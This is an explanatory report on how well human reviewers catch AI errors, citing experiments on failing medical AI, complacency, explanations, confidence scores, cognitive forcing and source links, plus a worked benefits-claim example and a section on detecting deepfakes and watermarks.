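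For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammogram-reading AI at 12 London screening sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. The AI recommends recalling a woman for further tests if her mammogram scores above a threshold, which the team had set using data from 2016. At the two services that ran the sites, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked mammograms about as well as before, so the team raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

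New equipment may have contributed. In the team's older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that setting a separate threshold for each device cut the number of mammograms an AI flagged by nearly a third.

Software updates can have similar effects. *The impact of updated imaging software* compares AI models for diagnosing breast cancer on ultrasound images made with old and new versions of the scanner's software. Performance held up for some models but not for others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that approved mammography AI systems also get regular updates. A new version may be better overall, but a reader who has learned where the old one tends to fail has to learn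 where the new one does.

Faulty inputs can also cause errors in a system that is otherwise working. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures in hospital software that warns doctors about prescriptions. All nine involved data on how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or as a cream. Some produced false warnings and others suppressed warnings that doctors needed. Doctors soon complain about false warnings but have no reason to complain when a needed warning never appears.

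Someone may also tamper with a system or its data. An attacker who wants the benefits office to pay false claims has good reason to keep the overall number of payments normal, so that nothing looks unusual.

### Why one case at a time hides the trend

Suppose the share of claims that the benefits system gets wrong rises from 5% to 15%. The official reviews 20 claims a day and catches half of the mistakes. He catches two or more mistakes on about 9% of days before the change, and none on about 21% of days after it. He can therefore learn little from an ordinary day about whether the error rate has risen.

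He would see the change if he kept a tally. Over 400 claims, he would catch about ten mistakes before the change and 30 after it. But the tally includes only the mistakes he catches. If the extra ones all come from a shared source, he may catch none of them, and the tally will stay at ten. (Monitoring across many cases belongs with the conditions that reviewers need.)

Tallying outcomes would be better, but they often arrive late or never. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that when the right answers are unavailable, covariate shift, a change in the inputs, is the only kind of shift that anyone can identify. The office could discover that more claimants have weekly earnings, but it could not tell from the claims alone that the system was still applying an old income limit.

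Kelly and colleagues discovered that the AI was recalling too many women when they totalled its recalls after about two weeks. The total would not have exposed an AI that recalled the right number of women but chose the wrong ones. Even the recall rate varied so much from week to week that they warn drift is hard to detect in this kind of screening. A single reader has much less evidence for judging the AI. Screening found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women in the trial, so someone who read 100 mammograms would have about a 45% chance of seeing no cancers.

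### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice a steep decline. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors (still training under supervision) and 11 experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with graphs of each sound and a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system.

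The instructions said the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. For those last ten, the sound and the graphs also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half first recorded their own answer and how confident they were in it, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case for themselves. The first answers also provided an unassisted baseline.

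Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation. In the other three, when the AI was less accurate, they did better than the AI but worse than the unassisted baseline, which did not change significantly.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants' 58% accuracy there is also the share of the AI's mistakes they caught. Random guessing would have caught half. Anyone who had realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer each time.

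After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability without being specifically asked about it. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed one.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The researchers had expected the opposite. The pattern across all four blocks was statistically significant, but with 24 people in each group, the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance. (Other tests of cognitive forcing belong with the ways of presenting AI advice.)

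Schlicker and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the last block's mismatched sound and graphs from that of its wrong recommendations. But the participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation had the same mismatched sound and graphs, and their first answers were not significantly worse than in earlier blocks. Their accuracy fell after they saw the recommendation, so they must have changed some right answers to wrong ones.

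Other limits matter more for how far the result applies elsewhere. More than a third of the participants were still students, and although experience made no detectable difference, 11 experienced doctors are too few to rule one out. The blocks always came in the same order. The decline was much more abrupt than most real ones, which should have made it easier to notice. But participants could not check a doubtful recommendation by examining the patient or looking at other test results, as a doctor in a clinic could.

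### Why the doctors doubted themselves

The participants who judged first became less confident in their first answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Their confidence had fallen significantly by the third block, but participants' trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own judgment when they disagreed with the AI.

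A calculation with invented numbers shows why this would be reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly on her own, believes the AI is right on 96%, and assumes its mistakes are independent of hers. She expects to disagree with it on 27% of sounds, including 24% where she is wrong and 3% where the AI is wrong. So when they disagree, by her estimate the odds are eight to one that the mistake is hers.

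If the AI's accuracy then drops to 50%, they will disagree on half of the sounds, and the AI will be wrong in three quarters of those disagreements. But if she still believes the outdated 96% figure, reasons as she did before, and never learns the right answers, the extra disagreements will look to her like evidence that she is getting worse.

The evidence that confidence fell before trust is thin. Over the whole experiment, average confidence after seeing the recommendation fell by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust fell by 0.37. Participants differed from one another much more in their trust than in their confidence, and they rated their trust less often, so a fall in trust may have taken longer to become statistically detectable even if it began at the same time. The researchers call their interpretation that confidence fell first tentative.

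### Physicians who saw how their patients did

People might correct their view of an AI system if they saw the results of following it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

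The classification was worthless, because patients with either label were equally likely to recover. In the first experiment the drug worked moderately well for everyone, and in the second it had no effect. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
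|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "high sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive and came to believe that the drug worked better for those patients. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug worked. After finishing, the 105 physicians in the first experiment rated the reliability of the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI made a significant difference to how often they gave the drug. The same team had found the same pattern in 2025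 among internet users with no medical training.

The physicians followed the labels, and this produced results that seemed to confirm them. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 others. Because the drug worked, about 19 of the patients labelled highly sensitive recovered, compared with only 14 of the others. Someone who compared those totals would conclude that the AI was right. A physician could see the error only by comparing patients who had taken the drug, about 70% of whom recovered whatever their label.

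That comparison would not always have settled the question for a single physician, because with so few patients the two recovery rates would differ by 15 percentage points or more about three times in ten by chance. But chance differences should favour each label equally often, so they cannot explain why the physicians as a group rated the drug 18.5 points higher for one label.

The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. A physician who compared treated with untreated patients would usually have found a difference within about 24 points of zero, far below a rating of 67.6. But patients often recovered, and the physicians saw many recoveries after treatment. People in that position tend to credit the treatment, which Vinas and colleagues call an illusion of causality.

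Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons could justify giving the drug according to the labels, particularly at the start, but they are a weaker justification for the final ratings, in which the physicians judged what the drug had done.

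The labels were wrong from the first patient, so the experiments tested whether people correct a mistaken belief after seeing outcomes, not whether they notice a decline. A real decline might be harder to recognise, because the reviewer would also remember times when the system was right.

### What a good record does to attention

Complacency is checking an automated system less carefully than its risks warrant because it has worked well so far. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments on how complacency develops. People came to rely more over time on AI that gave them direct answers than on AI that supported their own thinking. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is a policy argument and gives no sample sizes or error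 rates, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

Reviewers may also have good reason to spend less time checking a good system, because each mistake takes longer to find when mistakes are rare. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so a better system can produce worse results once a person is involved. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a related analysis by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. They add that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail.

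People who search for something uncommon, such as a weapon in airport luggage, miss a larger share of their targets than people who search for something common. This rare-target effect could make an official miss a mistake in a file he reads, whereas complacency makes him skip the file. If the system gets worse, mistakes are no longer rare, and he should catch a larger share of them in the files he reads. But he may still skip files out of habits he formed when the system was good.

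Holland and Neyedli (2025) found signs of such a lasting effect in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*. They paid 80 people to judge whether 300 images contained more orange or more blue. The split was always 51 to 49, which made the task hard. An automated aid gave a recommendation for each image. For half the participants, the aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in steps of ten points, and for the other half it rose from 50% to 100%. Participants learned the right answer after every image.

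People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout the experiment, even at the end, when its recommendations were no better than chance. In both groups, participants' accuracy followed the aid's reliability, but their trust did not. Accuracy followed reliability more closely among people who had started with the perfect aid, which suggests that they continued to rely on it as it got worse.

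### When people did adjust

People can roughly judge how good a system is if its reliability stays the same. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people who worked with a less reliable aid gave it an average trust score of 2.30, compared with 3.14 among those who worked with a more reliable one. People seem to find it harder to revise their first impression of a system.

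In an earlier version of the colour experiment, people adjusted slightly to changes in the aid's reliability. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had participants answer before they saw the aid's answer, and did not tell them the correct one. When the aid disagreed with them, people whose aid was getting worse tended to switch to its answer less often over time, and people whose aid was improving tended to switch more often. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Trust ratings did not change, and the accuracy of people's final answers still rose and fell with the aid's. An office that surveyed its reviewers about trust could therefore miss a change in how they use a system.

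A warning may help people notice errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had read that the AI could be wrong reported finding errors in its results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. Both figures are far higher than the share of Schlicker's participants who noticed a decline, but the participants were asked different questions, and a person can notice several errors without realising that they are becoming more frequent. Participants who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to rate the AI as more helpful, so those who most needed to change their view of it were least inclined to.

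Software can also warn people that a case looks unfamiliar. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes an online study in which participants saw health predictions with a confidence score based on how closely the data resembled the AI's training data. Participants trusted low-scoring predictions less and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. With this kind of warning, reviewers don't have to detect the trend themselves, but it works only for faults that make the input look unusual, so it would miss a false wage of £1,840 that looks like any other wage.

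The quiz teams adjusted most clearly, by muting unreliable AI agents, though they did so late. They found out the right answers quickly and often knew enough to recognise an agent's mistake. The people judging colours also found out the right answers, but could barely tell orange from blue without the aid. The physicians saw outcomes, but could not tell from a single recovery whether a label was right. Feedback seems to help most when reviewers can recognise a failure from one case and can do the task without the system.

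Visible failures can also make people trust a system too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which summarises earlier research on automation, reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect. It also reports that people can perform worse with an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time than with no aid. Similarly, participants in the heart-sound study fell below their unassisted baseline once the AI's accuracy dropped to 60%. If an office learns that its system has become that unreliable, and its staff can still do the work without it, switching the system off is likely to protect claimants better than telling officials to be more careful.

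## Which ways of presenting AI advice help people judge it?

An office that keeps using its AI system can still change what the reviewer sees. It could show reasons for the advice, a confidence score, or links to the file. It could also require the reviewer to commit to a view before seeing the advice, or tell them afterwards whether they were right. Researchers have tested all of these aids, but mostly on people with no stake in the task. Of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews, 20 recruited lay people.

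### Explanations and the effort of checking them

An explanation should help because a bad reason can give away a bad answer, as when a recommended refusal cites an out-of-date income limit.

Experiments have mostly failed to find this benefit. Berger and colleagues note that in Vaccaro's 2024 review, neither explanations nor confidence scores led people and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. Explanations can even make people accept more wrong advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which people who saw explanations relied more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. One suggested reason is that people trust advice more when it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation says.

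Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of accepting the AI's advice, checking it, or doing the task alone. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, they have little reason to check it. For example, judging an AI's reasons for its answer to a reading-comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage. On this account, explanations reduce overreliance when checking them is much easier than doing the task.

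The team tested this with a simulated AI that helped people find the exits of mazes. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers with an explanation, and explanations that were easier to follow helped more. Paying more for right answers also reduced overreliance, although a bonus had made no consistent difference in the experiment on company emissions.

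Explanations work unusually well for mazes because a proposed route is much easier to follow than to find, and a bad one runs into a wall. A sum or a date in a benefits file is similarly easy to check. But if the system flags a claimant's account of her income as inconsistent, the official has to read the account to verify that.

Showing all the working probably also helps. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. But even complete working can rest on a false figure. "March income of £1,840 exceeds the limit of £1,500" is correctly reasoned and easy to check, but it would still lead the official to refuse the rent claim.

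### Radiologists and three kinds of advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for a language model's advice in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A randomly chosen control group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

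| Format of the advice | GPT-4's leading diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, no fewer than when they saw hardly any explanation, though they accepted more of the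 right ones.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. This five-point difference could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage that radiologists who saw the reasoning had over those who saw only a diagnosis. The reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every format, but the percentages imply that there were only eight such cases. Another analysis adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right and still favoured the reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from better judgment and how much from better advice.

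The list result is more worrying, because doctors are used to considering several diagnoses and a list looks like a safeguard. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities can seem like a complete set, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. The size of the effect is uncertain because the list put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases, including some where the other formats gave the right one, and radiologists may have reached some of those wrong diagnoses on their own.

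Spitzer and colleagues also warn that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Checking the argument in the explanation can still help a reader judge the diagnosis, but finding it sound does not show that the model will reason soundly about the next patient.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score should help the reviewer see which advice needs the most attention. Scores are well calibrated when they match how often the advice proves right. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes ten forecasts at 80% confidence, about eight should come true. Ten forecasts are too few to test calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get seven or fewer right about 32% of the time.

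A calibrated confidence score can still be useless for choosing which claims to review. Suppose two systems each decide 90 out of 100 claims correctly. The first shows 90% confidence on every claim. The second shows 97.5% on 80 claims, of which it gets two wrong, and 60% on the other 20, of which it gets eight wrong. Both are calibrated. An official with time to review 20 claims would have to pick the first system's at random, and would find two of its ten mistakes on average. With the second system, the official could review the 20 low-scoring claims and find eight of the ten.

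Scores also go out of date. Suppose that last year the benefits system was right on 80% of the claims it scored at 80%. Then the delivery depot opens, and 300 of every 1,000 claims with that score now come from drivers whose weekly earnings vary. The system is right on only half of the drivers' claims, so their scores are 30 points too high. It is still right on 80% of the other 700 claims. Overall, it gets 150 plus 560 claims right, or 71%, while the screen still shows 80%.

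The doctors who judged heart sounds had a similar problem with the outdated 96% figure. An office could detect an outdated score by establishing the right answer for 200 randomly chosen recent claims that the system had scored at 80%. If the score were still accurate, the system should have got about 160 right, and a result of 142 or fewer would occur by chance only about once in a thousand checks. The office would need evidence from outside the wage database, or it would count the system as right whenever the system and the database were both wrong. A system can likewise be 99% confident about the rent claim because it has compared two numbers correctly, but its score doesn't reflect whether the employer filed the wages twice.

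Another difficulty is that current language models cannot reliably express how uncertain they are, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. A phrase such as "it is likely that" in a model's summary should not count as a measured probability.

There is little evidence that showing people the AI's confidence improves their decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists showing uncertainty among the measures that had no effect, on the basis of one study. Confidence scores may be more useful to the office than to individual officials, for example for deciding which claims get a full reading. That use depends on how well the scores separate right advice from wrong, but it does not require officials to interpret a percentage correctly for each claim.

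### Deciding before the advice appears

Cognitive forcing came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt hasty judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in the meal.

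Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Forcing designs made others answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time when they saw its advice immediately and 48% of the time with forcing. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice and 27% of the time with forcing. People who had no AI picked it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid only part of the harm. Forcing did not significantly reduce how often people copied the AI's whole answer, including the replacement. Telling people when the AI was unsure worked no better than the explanation alone.

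Forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Across all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. The 19-point gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong would by itself have raised the average by almost five points. The average rose by only one, so accuracy must have fallen by about five points on the other questions. An office whose system is rarely wrong could therefore do worse with forcing, unless following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

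Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two newer kinds of forcing on 214 people who reviewed AI-written drafts and the plans behind them. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. One group identified the assumptions behind the AI's plan, a second did a what-if exercise, saying how the result would differ if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group missed the fewest planted errors and the what-if group missed the most. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that did no exercise. Participants nevertheless rated the what-if exercise as more helpful than the assumptions exercise.

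The abstract's claim that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than these comparisons support. In an analysis that adjusts for differences between participants, that group even has the lowest accuracy, but the analysis also reverses which tasks were harder, so it may contain a coding error. The study is best treated as evidence that the choice of exercise matters and that an office should not choose by asking reviewers which one they like.

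Other tests found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Judging first also did not help participants in the heart-sound experiment.

The meal and heart-sound experiments differ in what people could do when they disagreed with the AI. If a plate holds chicken, broccoli and rice, and the AI recognises only the chicken and broccoli, a person who has already chosen the rice can look again and see that the AI missed it. The heart-sound participants saw only the word "normal" or "abnormal", with no reasons to examine. They could replay the recording, but they had already heard it, and the 96% figure gave them reason to think they had misheard. Predictions about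 violence are even harder to check by looking again, because the event has not happened yet.

Judging first may therefore help mainly when the reviewer can go back to evidence that settles a disagreement. This is a guess, because the experiments also differed in participants, tasks and error rates, and the meal experiment combined three forcing methods, only one of which made people answer first. If the guess is right, judging first should work for the rent claim, where a payslip can settle the matter, and help less with judging whether a claimant is honest.

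*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists a positive effect for cognitive forcing, but cites only one study for this, apparently Buçinca's, so the review adds no independent support. It also reports that 20 of its 22 studies had people decide before they saw the advice, usually because researchers wanted to measure how often people changed their minds. People in such studies often follow wrong advice even after judging first. Judging first may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions made physicians more accurate if they came before the physicians formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards.

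### Links and quoted passages

A link beside each statement in a summary should make a false statement easier to catch. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a language model's answers came with sources, people relied less on the wrong answers and more on the right ones. This is a better result than forcing produced in the meal experiment, where people also rejected more good advice. According to the paper, junk sources and broken links would presumably not help.

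Links to sources help people judge AI advice only if they open them. Legal citations also let readers check a claim against its source, but in Hannah Payne's murder case the prosecutor, the judge and Payne's own lawyer all missed the false ones. One case cannot show how often people check sources, but these readers had more reason to check than most. Ibrahim and colleagues list citations among the features that make a language model sound like an expert, so citations that readers don't open can even do harm.

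Suppose an official reads 20 summaries a day, each with 12 linked statements, and the sources do not support 5% of the statements. He will read 12 unsupported statements a day. If he opens one link in ten at random, he will check about one of them. His office can measure both rates for its own system if its software records how often officials open links and someone compares 100 randomly chosen statements with their sources. If the sources support all 100, the true share of unsupported statements is probably below 3%.

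Showing the passage itself would save the official from opening anything. It also comes close to the condition Vasconcelos and colleagues identified, because reading two lines from page 42 is much easier than reading 60 pages. The software should copy the passage directly from the file, since a language model can misquote it, as happened with the false quotations in court filings. Even an accurate passage can mislead if the next page contradicts it, and passages are no better than links at revealing what the advice leaves out.

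### Feedback and training

Feedback should help people learn when to believe the system. Berger and colleagues found that it mattered most in studies that also showed explanations. With both, people and the AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 worse. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because an explanation gives people something to learn from. An official who finds out he wrongly refused a claim can look back at the system's reasons and remember which one misled him.

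The estimate of 0.30 is based on only 24 measured effects, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. Its uncertainty range is −0.18 to 0.48. The studies that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways, although the pattern held when the team adjusted for the characteristics that Vaccaro's team had examined. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Most of this research therefore describes beginners, and experienced reviewers who get good feedback may do better.

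Feedback does not always correct people; the physicians kept believing in worthless AI labels despite feedback. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that learning suffers when feedback is late or unreliable, as it would be in most benefits offices.

Instruction alone has a mixed record. It helped Skitka's students with only one of the two kinds of automation error, and a language model's bad suggestions still affected physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy. An office could instead have officials practise on old claims for which someone has confirmed the real income by phoning the employer, and give them the correct answer after each one. The set should include claims on which the wage database was wrong, or officials will learn from the practice to trust the database.

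### A decision sheet for the rent claim

The benefits office could replace its half-page summary with a sheet that sets out the evidence for the official to judge. The table shows how six lines of the sheet might look for the rent claim and which of them have experimental support.

| Line on the sheet | What it would show | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | Wage database: £1,840 for March. Payslip, page 42: £920 for March | Experimental support: sources helped people judge a language model's answers |
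| What the summary left out | The claimant's letter, page 41, which says that the wage record is wrong | Reasonable proposal |
| Source dates | The date of the payslip, the last update to the wage record, and the start date of the income limit | Reasonable proposal |
| Independent sources | For £1,840: one, the payroll filing. For £920: one, the payslip | Reasonable proposal |
| Stated uncertainty | How often recent advice with this score was right, and when the office last checked | Tested, with little sign of benefit |
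| What would change the answer | Evidence that March income was £1,500 or less | Tested, with mixed results |

The last line resembles what researchers call a counterfactual. Ziadeh and Knoche report that in some studies counterfactuals made people feel better informed and spend longer considering a recommendation, but in others they only added to the workload. The what-if exercise in Ghosh's experiment did not help. But reading a line that names the missing evidence takes less effort than doing an exercise, and the official learns from it what to look for on page 42.

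The AI system should not fill in the second line by itself, because a system that overlooked the letter could overlook it again. Ordinary software can list every document the claimant sent that the summary does not cite. The fourth line requires someone to know where each database gets its figures. (Establishing where material came from, and whether it is authentic, is a separate subject.)

The office could put the recommendation at the bottom of the sheet and have the official enter his own figure for March income before he reads it. On this claim, he would then have the payslip in front of him when he saw that the system's figure differed from his. If the sheet added three minutes to each of his 20 daily claims, it would take an extra hour a day. The office could reduce this by using the sheet only when the system recommends refusal, but then it would not help him catch wrongful payments.

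## How can a reviewer establish where material came from?

The decision sheet for the rent claim has a line for the number of independent sources behind each figure. To fill it in, the official has to know where each document came from and whether it is genuine. People are poor at spotting fakes by looking closely at a document, though that may be his first instinct.

### Judging by eye and ear

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers in which 86,155 people tried to tell synthetic material from real. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, reports average accuracy of 55.5%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. People did best on audio (62%) and worst on text (52%), but the uncertainty ranges for all four kinds of material include 50%.

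The team finished its search in October 2024, and generators have improved since. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real videos and 18 made with recent AI tools. Participants recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still image as fake, but only 43% of those made from a text description. They also mistook 36% of the real clips for fakes.

The share of fakes people detect means little without the share of genuine videos they wrongly call fake. In *DF26* (2026), a test with newer video generators, people called 25.2% of clips from the most convincing generator fake, barely more than the 24% of genuine videos they called fake. They did better on clips from Google's Veo 3.1, calling 47.5% fake.

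A larger study, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), had three reviewers judge each of 17,850 videos. They identified 60.3% of the generated videos and mistook 22.8% of the real ones for generated. An official who did equally well on 1,000 files, 20 of them fake, would flag 12 fakes and 223 genuine files, so only about one in 20 flags would be right.

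Some older results are more encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how well people can spot today's fakes. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes a test in which more than 50,000 people recognised 76% of AI-generated photographs and 74% of genuine ones. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites research in which detection rates fell substantially for images from more advanced models.

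Training helps somewhat. In Diel's review, accuracy averaged 65% in experiments that gave people training, AI support or exaggerated versions of the fakes. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found 62.2% accuracy in similar experiments on faces, but advise caution about the practical value of that result. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, call the results of such interventions mixed.

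Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that people who are naturally exceptional at recognizing faces were better than others at spotting synthetic ones. But those synthetic faces came from an older type of generator, and a person who learns to look for its flaws may find none in the output of a newer one.

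### Detectors and rare fakes

A detector is a program trained on genuine and generated files to tell the two apart. It gives each file a score, and whoever runs it sets the threshold above which it flags a file as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. Detectors can identify fakes from some traces that people cannot see, as they did in *DF26*.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. A benefits office runs it on 1,000 files, 20 of them fake. It flags 18 of the fakes and 49 of the 980 genuine files, so only about 27% of its flags are right. Refusing every claim with a flagged file would stop 18 people with fake documents but also turn away 49 with genuine ones.

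How far the office can trust a flag depends on how common fakes are, even if the detector stays the same:

| Fakes among 1,000 files | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 2 | About 50 | 3% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

The detector is still useful for choosing which files to check. If the official needs 15 minutes to confirm a document by phone, checking the 67 flagged files will take him about 17 hours, or just under an hour for each fake he finds. Checking all 1,000 would take 250 hours, or 12.5 hours for each fake. However, if he checks only the flagged files, he will miss two fakes among the other 933.

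These figures hold only if the detector stays as accurate as advertised. Suppose a new generator becomes popular and the detector catches only half of the fakes. It would then flag 59 files instead of 67 and miss ten fakes instead of two. The office would probably attribute the drop in flagged files to chance.

Shin (2026) reports in *AI in the Age of Fake (Imagined) Content* that safeguards of this kind often stop working within months as generators improve. N+ reports in *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo* that Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, told American judges in October 2026 that she did not expect there to be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in future.

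An office that buys a detector anyway should test it on the kind of material the office receives, such as claimants' photographs of creased payslips. The test should include some forgeries made without AI, because a detector of AI content may not flag a payslip on which a claimant has changed one digit with ordinary editing software.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden mark that a generator adds while it makes the content, so that software can recognise it later. Google's SynthID, for example, marks an image by altering its pixels too slightly for people to notice.

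Marking text takes a different method from marking images, because text has no pixels to alter. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from several likely candidates. Mike Masnick explains on the technology site Techdirt that the model's maker can slightly bias those choices. In one common design, a secret key determines which candidates the model favours at each point, and anyone with the key can count how many favoured words a text contains.

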